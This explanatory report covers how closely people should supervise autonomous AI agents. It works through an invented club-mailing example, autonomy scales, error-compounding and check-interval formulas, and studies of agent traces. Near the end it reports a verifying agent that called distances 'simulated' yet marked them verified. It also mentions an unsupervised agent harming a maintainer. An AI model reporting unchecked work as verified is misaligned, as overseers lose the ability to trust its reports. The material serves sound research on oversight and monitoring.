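# Human Supervision of Autonomous AI Agents in Low-Stakes Uses, and When to Intervene

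## What supervising an agent means and when stakes are low

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps towards a goal. Its tools may let it search the web, edit files, run code, make payments or send messages. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent may already have acted on a mistake by the time someone notices it. Supervision means everything a person does to watch, approve, correct or stop an agent. Many people let agents work with very little of it, usually on jobs that look harmless. This raises the questions of how much supervision such agents need, and how the timing of an intervention determines whether anyone can still put an error right.

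In an invented example, the secretary of a club with 300 members gives an agent the mailing list and asks it to announce the annual dinner. The secretary is the agent's operator, the person who starts it and can stop it. At step 3, the agent reads the date "5/6" in the committee's minutes as 6 May, though the committee meant 5 June. It then competently tidies the address list, adds a calendar entry, drafts the text and schedules a reminder. At step 40, it sends 300 people an invitation for the wrong evening. The misreading is an error, which is a wrong state during the run, and it leads to a failure, which is a wrong result at the end, when the invitation goes out. The misreading is also a compounding error, one that later steps build on, because the calendar entry, draft and reminder all use the wrong date.

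### The agent loop and the trace

An agent observes, decides and acts, then observes again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At step 3, the agent observes the text of the minutes. The model decides what the text means and what to do next, then acts through a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to write to the calendar. The result becomes part of the next observation. From step 4 onwards, some of what the agent observes is its own work, so if it checks the calendar, the entry will seem to confirm 6 May. The agent may reread the minutes at step 20 and correct itself, which is called self-recovery, but nothing in the loop makes it do so.

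*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that the user of an agent hands over discretion as well as labour. The secretary delegated the typing and, without thinking about it, the decision about how to read an ambiguous date.

A run leaves behind its output and a trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. A good trace of the dinner run would hold the minutes as the agent received them, any reasoning the model wrote down, and every tool call with its inputs and results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates auditability (whether anyone can reconstruct the agent's actions) from legibility (whether people can understand them). A trace that shows only "6 May" entering the calendar is auditable but not legible. Written reasoning helps, though the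 same document cites Anthropic research suggesting that such reasoning does not always match what the model computed.

### Three forms of supervision

A person can supervise an agent by requiring approval before it acts, either for every action or only for actions of a given kind. Monitoring means that a person or software watches the agent as it works, and in this report it includes the power to interrupt. Review means reading what the agent did after its actions have taken effect.

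Suppose the secretary needs half a minute to read and approve one step. Approving all forty takes twenty minutes, long enough for the secretary to write the invitation. Approving only the final mailing takes half a minute, but the secretary will see a well-written invitation with a plausible date and will catch the error only by remembering the right date or looking it up. A useful approval therefore has to include time for checking. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a request include the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of impact and the history of the run. For the dinner, that history would have to lead the secretary back to the minutes.

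Waiting for approval also delays the agent's work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that works out which planned actions depend on the one awaiting consent and lets the agent proceed with the rest. The agent could go on tidying addresses while the invitation awaits approval.

Reducing the attention that supervision requires is harder. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and another that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the busier reviewer is approving requests out of habit, and a dangerous action slips through. Referring only risky actions is difficult because people disagree about which actions are risky. On 125 hand-labelled actions, the paper found only moderate agreement between reviewers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what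 chance would produce). Operators also can't infer from an agent's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

Monitoring an entire run takes a person as long as the run itself. Software can take over much of the watching, flagging anomalies and either halting the agent or calling a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that such systems can cost about as much as the agents they watch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a widely used example. On several plans of this coding agent, a classifier checks each tool call instead of prompting the user, and is intended to block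 actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Such a classifier might well stop a mass mailing, but a wrong date in a draft is outside its scope because the error is neither irreversible nor destructive. Human monitoring has limits too. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

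Reviewing the agent's work afterwards usually takes the least effort. The secretary can read the trace on Sunday evening, or read only one trace in five, but she can't take back an invitation the agent has already sent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accepts logging and a later check for low-risk navigation, but reserves previews and explicit approval for high-impact actions.

### The correction window

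The correction window is the time between the start of an error and its first effect that nobody can undo. In the example, it opens at step 3 and closes at step 40. Correction gets harder gradually for most of the run, then abruptly when the window closes. At step 4 it takes a one-line change. At step 39 it means changing the draft, the calendar and the reminder, which is tedious, but the mistake has not yet left the club's computer. At step 41 the only remedy is a second email with an apology.

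*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts the consequence sharply: when an agent consults a person after an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, in which expected harm is a product of three terms:

EH = PHA × SGH × BR

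PHA is the probability of a harmful action, SGH is the severity of the harm if it happens, and BR is the "blast radius", or how widely people feel the harm. In the model, an operator can limit harm in three ways: reviewing actions to catch harmful ones, keeping the ability to undo harm, and preventing harm by removing the agent's means of causing it. When harm is irreversible, neither review nor the ability to undo harm can replace prevention. For the club, prevention would mean giving the agent permission to save drafts but not to send them.

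Operators can also lengthen the window. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends preferring reversible actions, such as drafts, dry runs and deletion into a recycle bin. An outbox that holds mail for a day would work well for the club if somebody checks it. But an agent may take forty steps in three minutes, which leaves a secretary who checks every evening with practically no window.

### Four properties of low stakes

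A low-stakes deployment is one in which the operator expects any single mistake to be minor and reversible. That expectation can be wrong in several ways, because "low stakes" covers four properties that can vary independently: the size of the harm, its reversibility, who bears it, and how soon a mistake becomes apparent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), illustrates the size of the stakes by contrasting an agent that summarises internal meetings with one that executes financial transactions. It illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails outsiders, and it lists sending communications, permanent deletion and payments as irreversible. Partnership on AI likewise rates scheduling as low-stakes and sending communications as irreversible. The dinner agent both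 schedules and sends communications. Irreversible actions may be rare, at about 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but the dinner run still included one in its forty calls.

The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) helps distinguish who bears the harm because it scores an action's reversibility separately from its scope. Scope is whether the effect stays among the user's own objects or reaches another party, an external address or something shared. A deleted private note and a misdirected email may be equally hard to reverse, but only the email affects someone else.

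The time it takes to discover a mistake gets less attention than it should. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, notes that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines its lowest risk tier by easy verification, with information retrieval and human-reviewed drafting as examples. But even an easily verified mistake goes unnoticed if nobody checks. Anyone with the minutes could check the dinner date against them in seconds, yet the error might not be noticed until people arrive at a locked hall on 6 May.

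The secretary only has to apologize, but a member who took the day off and bought a non-refundable train ticket loses time and money. The task was low-stakes for the operator, who decided how closely to watch the agent, but not for a third party. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* makes the same point about restaurant bookings, where a wrong date seems a trivial risk if one ignores the restaurant's lost profits. In the MJ Rathbun incident of February 2026, a nearly unsupervised agent also harmed an outsider, a volunteer software maintainer.

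Small harms also add up. If each of 300 members loses ten minutes to the confusion, the club loses fifty hours, though no member loses enough to complain about. Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* gives this a mathematical form. It calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a long period. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before a correction takes effect. Over T decisions, the aim is to do worse than a well-behaved system by at most on the order of ρk√T. This bound is useful only when ρk, the damage the system can do before correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

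Christiano is writing about training AI models, where correction means retraining, but the product also applies fairly naturally to an operator. An agent that sends twelve messages a day, each wasting ten minutes of someone's time, wastes two hours if the operator notices within a day and 120 hours if the operator takes two months. The task is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as low-stakes depends partly on the supervision, and an operator cannot establish that the stakes are low and then stop looking. Christiano adds that even where every decision is small, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the system is doing.

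### Reasons to leave an agent alone, and reasons not to

The plainest reason for minimal supervision is that supervising takes work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be a significant burden and undermine the point of having an autonomous agent at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows that an organisation might accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls where the potential harm is minor. An hour of supervision isn't worthwhile if it prevents only ten minutes of trouble. But that comparison has to include the trouble caused to everyone, and the operator has little incentive to count other people's losses, such as the members' train tickets.

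Some operators want to find out what an agent does by itself. A secretary who corrects the date at step 5 will never learn whether the agent would have caught it at step 20. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a test on this idea in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a person becomes more involved with each round, first approving and rejecting actions and then advising, until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass measures how autonomously it can work. They also suggest that intervention can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. For full autonomy, however, they look to closed environments that keep the consequences away from the outside world. On a live mailing list, a mistake would reach 300 members who never agreed to be part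 of a test.

These reasons must be weighed first against the lost chances to correct the agent, since a correction window closes whether or not anyone is watching. Responsibility also becomes less clear. IMDA warns that accountability diffuses when several parties are involved in an agent, and the secretary, the firm that sold the agent and the developer of the model could each blame another. Naming the secretary as responsible does not settle the matter, because the secretary may be in what Passi and Singh, borrowing the term, call a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing.

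Some actions also cannot be explained later. If no one watched the agent and its trace records little, the club cannot tell whether the agent misread the minutes or the minutes contained a typing error, so the secretary does not know what to fix. If the agent misread them, it may make the same mistake with the next ambiguous date, which is unlikely if the cause was a typing error.

### A scale of autonomy

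Supervision comes in degrees, which Feng and colleagues divide into five levels by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment.

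| Level | User's role | What the user does | The dinner invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The secretary writes it and asks for better wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over | The agent drafts while the secretary fills in the details |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences; the agent leads | The agent asks about date and tone, then proceeds |
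| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and consents to consequential actions | The agent prepares everything and waits before sending |
| 5 | Observer | Reads logs; has only an emergency off-switch | The agent sends it |

The scale uses "operator" to mean a user who directs every step. All five levels have an operator in the wider sense of someone who starts the agent and can stop it.

Level 4 corresponds to approval before actions of a given kind, and Feng and colleagues think it ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions. It suits the club, leaving 39 steps to the agent and one to the secretary, as long as the agent recognises which step needs consent. Feng and colleagues list recognising such steps as an open problem. AWS avoids part of this problem by having people sort actions in advance. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones go ahead with the operator's knowledge,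 and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. Software outside the agent enforces the sorting, so the same agent can work freely on the address list but need approval to send anything.

Level 5 is imprecise because it covers both an observer who follows the log line by line and one who never opens it. Neither can correct the date; they can only shut the agent down. The levels also don't account for what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous but can do very little. By the same reasoning, a dinner agent at level 5 that can only save drafts is probably less of a threat to the members than one at level 4 that sends mail after a tired secretary approves it.

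## Mathematical models of compounding errors and of how often to check

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, regardless of what happened before. The probability that it completes one step without an error is 0.99. For two steps it is 0.99 × 0.99, and for a hundred it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The agent would complete the forty steps of the dinner invitation without an error 67% of the time.

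Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find how long a run an agent can complete without error. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the chance of success that the operator wants, the longest run is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693. This improvement would be hard to notice in a single step, but it lets the agent run ten times as long with the same chance of success. An agent can therefore make no errors in a short demonstration and still fail at most long jobs.

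The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an aid to intuition, and the evidence does not support either assumption very well.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit because one step may be a single click and another a whole program. METR, which evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. Models have improved a lot since then, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The calculations below use a 27-hour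 horizon as an example.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), converts the 50% horizon to other success rates by assuming a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has come. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives about 4.1 hours at 90% and 23.5 minutes at 99%.

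These figures measure the length of tasks, not how long an operator can leave an agent alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this misreading and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task from the 99% group might take the agent only a few minutes. The tasks are also mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark, and the human times come from skilled people new to the project. Those times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) calculates that if they were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

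Ord first found that a constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. The constant-hazard model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against METR's estimate of 15. Ord changed position in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, citing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used the Weibull curve, in which a parameter k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6.

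The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates an operator would want before leaving an agent alone. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 27 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p for the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. At β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

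| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.1 hours | 23.5 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 3 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 minutes |

Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish any because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on the method.

The hazard may also appear to fall only because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. At one hour the agent succeeds on 75% of tasks. A single constant hazard fitted to that figure would predict 5% success at ten hours, but the true figure is 47%, because nearly all the ten-hour successes come from the easy tasks. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord noted this possibility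 in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with β at or below 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves, so nobody can tell from the curve alone whether the hazard within a task falls, stays level or rises.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because the difficulty stays the same. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, GPT-5's chance of success on each would be between 40% and 63%. In six runs per task, METR's usual number, it would then succeed every time on at most 7% of the tasks. The hazard therefore clearly differs between tasks, though it could still be constant within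 each one. For an operator who gives an agent the same kind of job every week, a few trial runs of that job are probably more useful than the published horizon.

Zhao used METR's repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes within tasks and found no evidence that it falls. Zhao also compared runs made at different times and found signs of a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's first data release and for three of the five that could be tested in its second. But this second finding depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task stopped there.

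Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the effect. Chains of sums are not agent work, but the result makes a fixed error rate per step hard to believe, since the same step was more likely to fail in a longer task. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

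### When one error leads to another

An error may also make the next one more likely. The classic mathematical treatment comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's choices. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the gap between such a program's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the length of the run. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in situations the expert would meet. Its first mistake may lead to a situation its training didn't cover, and in the worst case it then goes wrong at every remaining step. Over T steps it has T chances to make that first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the gap is at most T²ε. If ε is 0.1%, the worst-case program spends on average about 5 steps of a 100-step run in error, and about 19 steps of a 200-step run.

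The bound grows only linearly with the length of the run, T, if the expert shows the learner what to do in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method of this kind, called DAgger, in 2011. With this method, the extra cost is at most on the order of uTε, where ε now measures departures in those situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost.

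DAgger uses the expert's corrections as training data, so the theorem does not apply directly to a secretary who supervises an agent that has already been trained. But u still plays the same role. A check that returns the agent to a correct state limits the damage one mistake can do, so the total damage grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

Ross and Bagnell's learner goes wrong because it is in an unfamiliar situation. A language model can also go wrong because its input includes its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers to control what share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly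 but still did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a history of errors with more errors.

Self-conditioning does not change the 37% chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after the first error. It adds errors to runs that already have one. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5% after the first error, a 100-step run contains about 2.5 errors on average instead of one, which leaves the operator more to repair and gives the agent more misleading material to work from.

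The evidence on whether newer models still behave this way is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But in *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found a small effect in Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks. They paused runs, inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history without changing the simulated house, and let the agent continue. Its success rate fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length. They also report that GPT-5.1 succeeded in 33% of runs that contained an error and 80.5% of runs without one, but this gap can't be attributed to the errors in the history, because hard tasks both cause errors and lower success.

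The newest models can even do better with a record of their failures. In the robot tasks of *LEAF* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 62% of the time when it retried without a history of earlier attempts and 86% when it kept one. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 58% and 79%. One plausible reason these results differ from Sinha and colleagues' is that the robot agents were retrying attempts that had visibly failed, whereas the history in Sinha's experiment presented wrong totals as correct. The club's wrong dinner date would also appear in the history as correct, so the robot results offer the club little reassurance.

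### The best interval between checks

Checks limit the damage but cost time, so there is a best interval between them. Let a check cost C steps' worth of time, let errors arrive once every M steps on average, and let the operator check every n steps. After an error the agent returns to the last approved state and does the work again. For each step of progress, the checks cost C/n. If errors show at once, as when a program crashes, they strike on average halfway through an interval and waste n/2 steps. The overhead per step is therefore about

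C/n + n/(2M)

which is lowest when n = √(2CM). John Young published this formula in 1974 for long computations, where the "check" consisted of saving a copy in case the computer failed. If a check costs 2 steps and errors come once per 100 steps, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 100) = 20 steps.

Agents' errors often stay hidden. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,074 runs in which an agent declared a planning task done. In 393 of them, the stored plan contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed to the agent as successfully set. When an error stays hidden until the next check, the agent wastes the whole interval instead of half of it. The overhead becomes C/n + n/M, and the best interval shrinks to √(CM), which here is √(2 × 100), or about 14 steps.

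Take a 100-step task with hidden errors, checks that never miss, and a full return to the last approved state. An interval of n steps is clean with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the agent needs 1/0.99ⁿ attempts on average to get through it. Each attempt costs n + 2 steps, including the check, and there are 100/n intervals. The expected total is

(100/n) × (n + 2) / 0.99ⁿ

| Check every | Expected checks | Agent's steps | Total, with checks |
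|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 101 | 101 | 303 |
| 10 steps | 11 | 111 | 133 |
| 20 steps | 6 | 122 | 134 |
| 50 steps | 3 | 165 | 172 |
| 100 steps | 3 | 273 | 279 |

The worst schedule in the table is a check after every step, which is even worse than checking only at the end. Intervals between 10 and 20 steps give nearly the same result, and the true minimum, about 132, comes from eight roughly equal intervals. Checking every 20 steps is a better choice than checking every 10 because it interrupts the operator about half as often, and the formula does not account for people tiring of checking.

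The result depends heavily on how long a check takes and how much the checker's time is worth. The dinner agent takes forty steps in three minutes, so a half-minute check lasts as long as about seven steps. If the secretary's minute is worth twenty of the agent's, the check is equivalent to about 133 steps. The best schedule for a 100-step task is then one check halfway and another at the end. Checking every 10 steps would take more than two and a half times as much total time, with the secretary's minutes weighted the same way. This is a reasonable argument for leaving agents alone, as long as they can undo and repeat their work.

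More reliable agents need fewer checks, but the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of the time between errors. If errors become a hundred times rarer, going from one per 100 steps to one per 10,000, the best interval for hidden errors grows only tenfold, from 14 steps to 141.

### Imperfect checks, irreversible actions and self-recovery

Real checks miss some errors. If each check catches an existing error with probability d, catching it takes 1/d checks on average, and the best interval falls to about √(dCM), or 10 steps instead of 14 for a check that catches half of all errors. More important, some errors reach the finished work. With one such check at the end of a 100-step task, 46% of the runs that the operator accepts contain an error. Checking every 10 steps, and returning to the point before the error whenever a check finds one, reduces this to about 10%.

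That improvement assumes that each check is a new chance to notice the error, which is often unrealistic. A secretary who reads "6 May" at step 10 without suspicion has no reason to suspect it at step 20. If half of all errors are invisible to the operator, about 40% of accepted runs are wrong however often the operator checks. The remedy then is a different kind of check, such as comparing the draft with the minutes. False alarms have less effect on how often to check. If an operator wrongly rejects one clean interval in ten, every schedule in the table takes 11% more work and their ranking stays the same.

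Irreversible actions change the calculation far more, because the formula assumes that an error does no harm beyond the work that must be redone. In the dinner run, a secretary who checks every 20 steps looks at step 20 and again after step 40, when the invitation has already gone out. The chance of an error in the 19 unchecked steps before the mailing is 17%. If a check takes as long as 2 steps, an extra one just before the mailing is worthwhile if a wrong mailing would do more harm than about 12 steps of wasted work, and a mailing to 300 people easily does that. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, checking before each one would add less than two steps to a 100-step run on average. Evenly spaced checks therefore suit reversible work, with an extra check needed before each irreversible action. The same trade-off between the burden of asking and the harm from a mistake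 determines when an agent should ask its user to confirm an action.

Even for reversible work, fully returning to the last approved state is harder than the formula implies, because an operator has to restore both the agent's record and the world it acted on. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the two disagree. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over a task after an agent had stored a wrong value. When they rewrote the record to show the agent storing the right value but left the wrong one in place, the models' accuracy on the remaining items fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% with an empty note.

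The formula also assumes that each retry is independent of the last. But an agent that returns to step 2 of the dinner run and reads the same minutes may well misread the date again. In tests on small models, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that deleting a failed call from the history before retrying made the agent 2.6 times as likely to repeat the identical call, with no gain in success. If an error recurs on every retry, the agent never finishes, and the expected number of steps is infinite rather than 134. The findings on robots, rewritten records and repeated calls all support undoing the effects of the error but telling the agent what went wrong.

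Self-recovery, by contrast, lengthens the best interval between checks. If the agent corrects a fraction r of its errors before the next check, with little loss, only the remaining errors matter, and the best interval becomes √(CM/(1 − r)). In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents corrected 56.8% of the later errors in 613 pairs of errors. Taken at face value, that rate would lengthen the interval from 14 steps to about 22. An operator who steps in sooner may discard work that the agent was about to repair, so an intervention helps only if the result is better than what the agent would have achieved alone. Self-correction after the mailing is no reason to postpone the check before it.

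The last assumption is that the error rate is constant. Where it varies, an operator can apply the formula to each part of the task separately and check more often where errors are frequent. In one of Zhao's experiments, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was about 0.3% per step when the task ended at step 24 and about 2.4% when it went on to step 48. If each check uses the equivalent of 2 steps, the formula gives intervals of about 26 and 9 steps for those rates. Zhao also gave the model the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, and its error rate fell to roughly that of a short task. If agents behave similarly, a check followed by a fresh start from a verified state prevents some later errors as well as catching earlier ones. Young's formula doesn't include that benefit, so it may recommend too few checks on long jobs.

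## When errors begin, surface and correct themselves in recorded runs

The formulas for the best interval between checks depend on how many errors an agent corrects by itself and how long the others stay hidden. Both have to be measured in real runs, and several groups of researchers have gone through recorded traces step by step to do so. Their results seem to conflict. In one collection, more than half of the errors on desktop tasks disappeared, usually within a few steps. In others, the errors that ruined a run began near its start and stayed hidden for most of it.

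### Errors that agents correct themselves

*When to Intervene?* covers 1,259 traces containing 1,403 errors. In 986 of the traces, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked with browsers, documents and spreadsheets on a desktop computer. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 worked on websites. In a typical error, an agent searching for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the mistake at step 5 and has the airline's site open again at step 8.

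Two language models annotated the traces separately. They marked where each error began, where the agent noticed it (if it visibly did) and where the trace showed the problem was gone. Three student researchers then checked every annotation and reread the whole trace together when the models disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels, so they may have missed mistakes that both models made.

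Agents corrected 659 of the 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of the 201 on web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about a step, and most of the long delays came from correcting it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and eventually pick the right product.

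The counting rule inflates these rates. An error that an agent corrects and then repeats counts as a new error, so an agent that clicks the wrong field five times and backs out each time has recovered from five errors. After one recovery, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The researchers suggest that agents learn from the first correction. Some types of error may also be easier to correct than others, in which case the types an agent had already corrected were more likely to be the easy ones.

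Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model also made fewer errors, so the number left uncorrected fell from about one per run to about one in every three runs. Both models are now well behind the best available, so current agents may well do better.

Correcting errors does not guarantee a finished task. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they corrected every error, 18.0% of those where they corrected some, and 20.6% of those where they corrected none. Correcting only some errors is no better than correcting none because one remaining error is often enough to spoil the result. Runs where agents corrected only some errors also had at least two errors to begin with, whereas runs where they corrected none may have had only one, and perhaps a harmless one.

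An agent can therefore correct a fairly large share of its errors but correct every error in only a small share of its runs. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of correcting each error, it would correct both errors in a two-error run 30% of the time and all three in a three-error run 16% of the time. An operator who sees an agent fix two mistakes learns little about whether a third remains.

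### Errors that sink a run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. (This is not the Zhao who wrote the work on hazards.) The agents combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three kinds of agent software. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers marked the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and the point of "lock-in", after which the agent did not recover. A language model drafted the labels, and two people then read the whole trace and settled each one.

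The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the decisive errors had happened by step 7, and half of the runs had locked in, meaning the agent could no longer recover on its own, by about step 12. A visible sign, if one appeared at all, typically came around step 16. Agents often had less time to recover than these figures suggest. The median gap between decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

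In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked and started building in the wrong folder. The researchers put lock-in at step 6. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository, and it said the agent was not in a repository.

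Lock-in describes what the agent went on to do, but a person might still have been able to correct the error. Someone who checked at step 20 could probably have moved the pages to the right folder in a minute. An operator can therefore have much longer to correct an error than the agent does.

In 57.9% of the failures, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread information that was available to it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. The club's agent made this kind of mistake when it took "5/6" to mean 6 May.

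*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from Villanova University, cites the coding study's finding that errors begin early and symptoms appear late, and looks more closely at the traces between the two. It covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly answering research questions. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. That median gap was only 5.5 steps, because many of the runs were short.

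Expressing an error's position as a percentage of the run can also make it look earlier than it was, because failing agents tend to keep going. Zhao and colleagues found that in 82% of failed runs, agents continued after lock-in without making real progress. If the median run had stopped at lock-in, the decisive error would have come at about step 7 of 12 instead of step 7 of 27. Step counts are therefore a better guide for an operator deciding when to check on a run.

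In 68 of the 95 Villanova runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 32 of these, that evidence was already there when the error was introduced. In 88% of the 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Agents tried to retry or replan in 34 runs, but none of these attempts removed the incorrect state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had led to the previous one.

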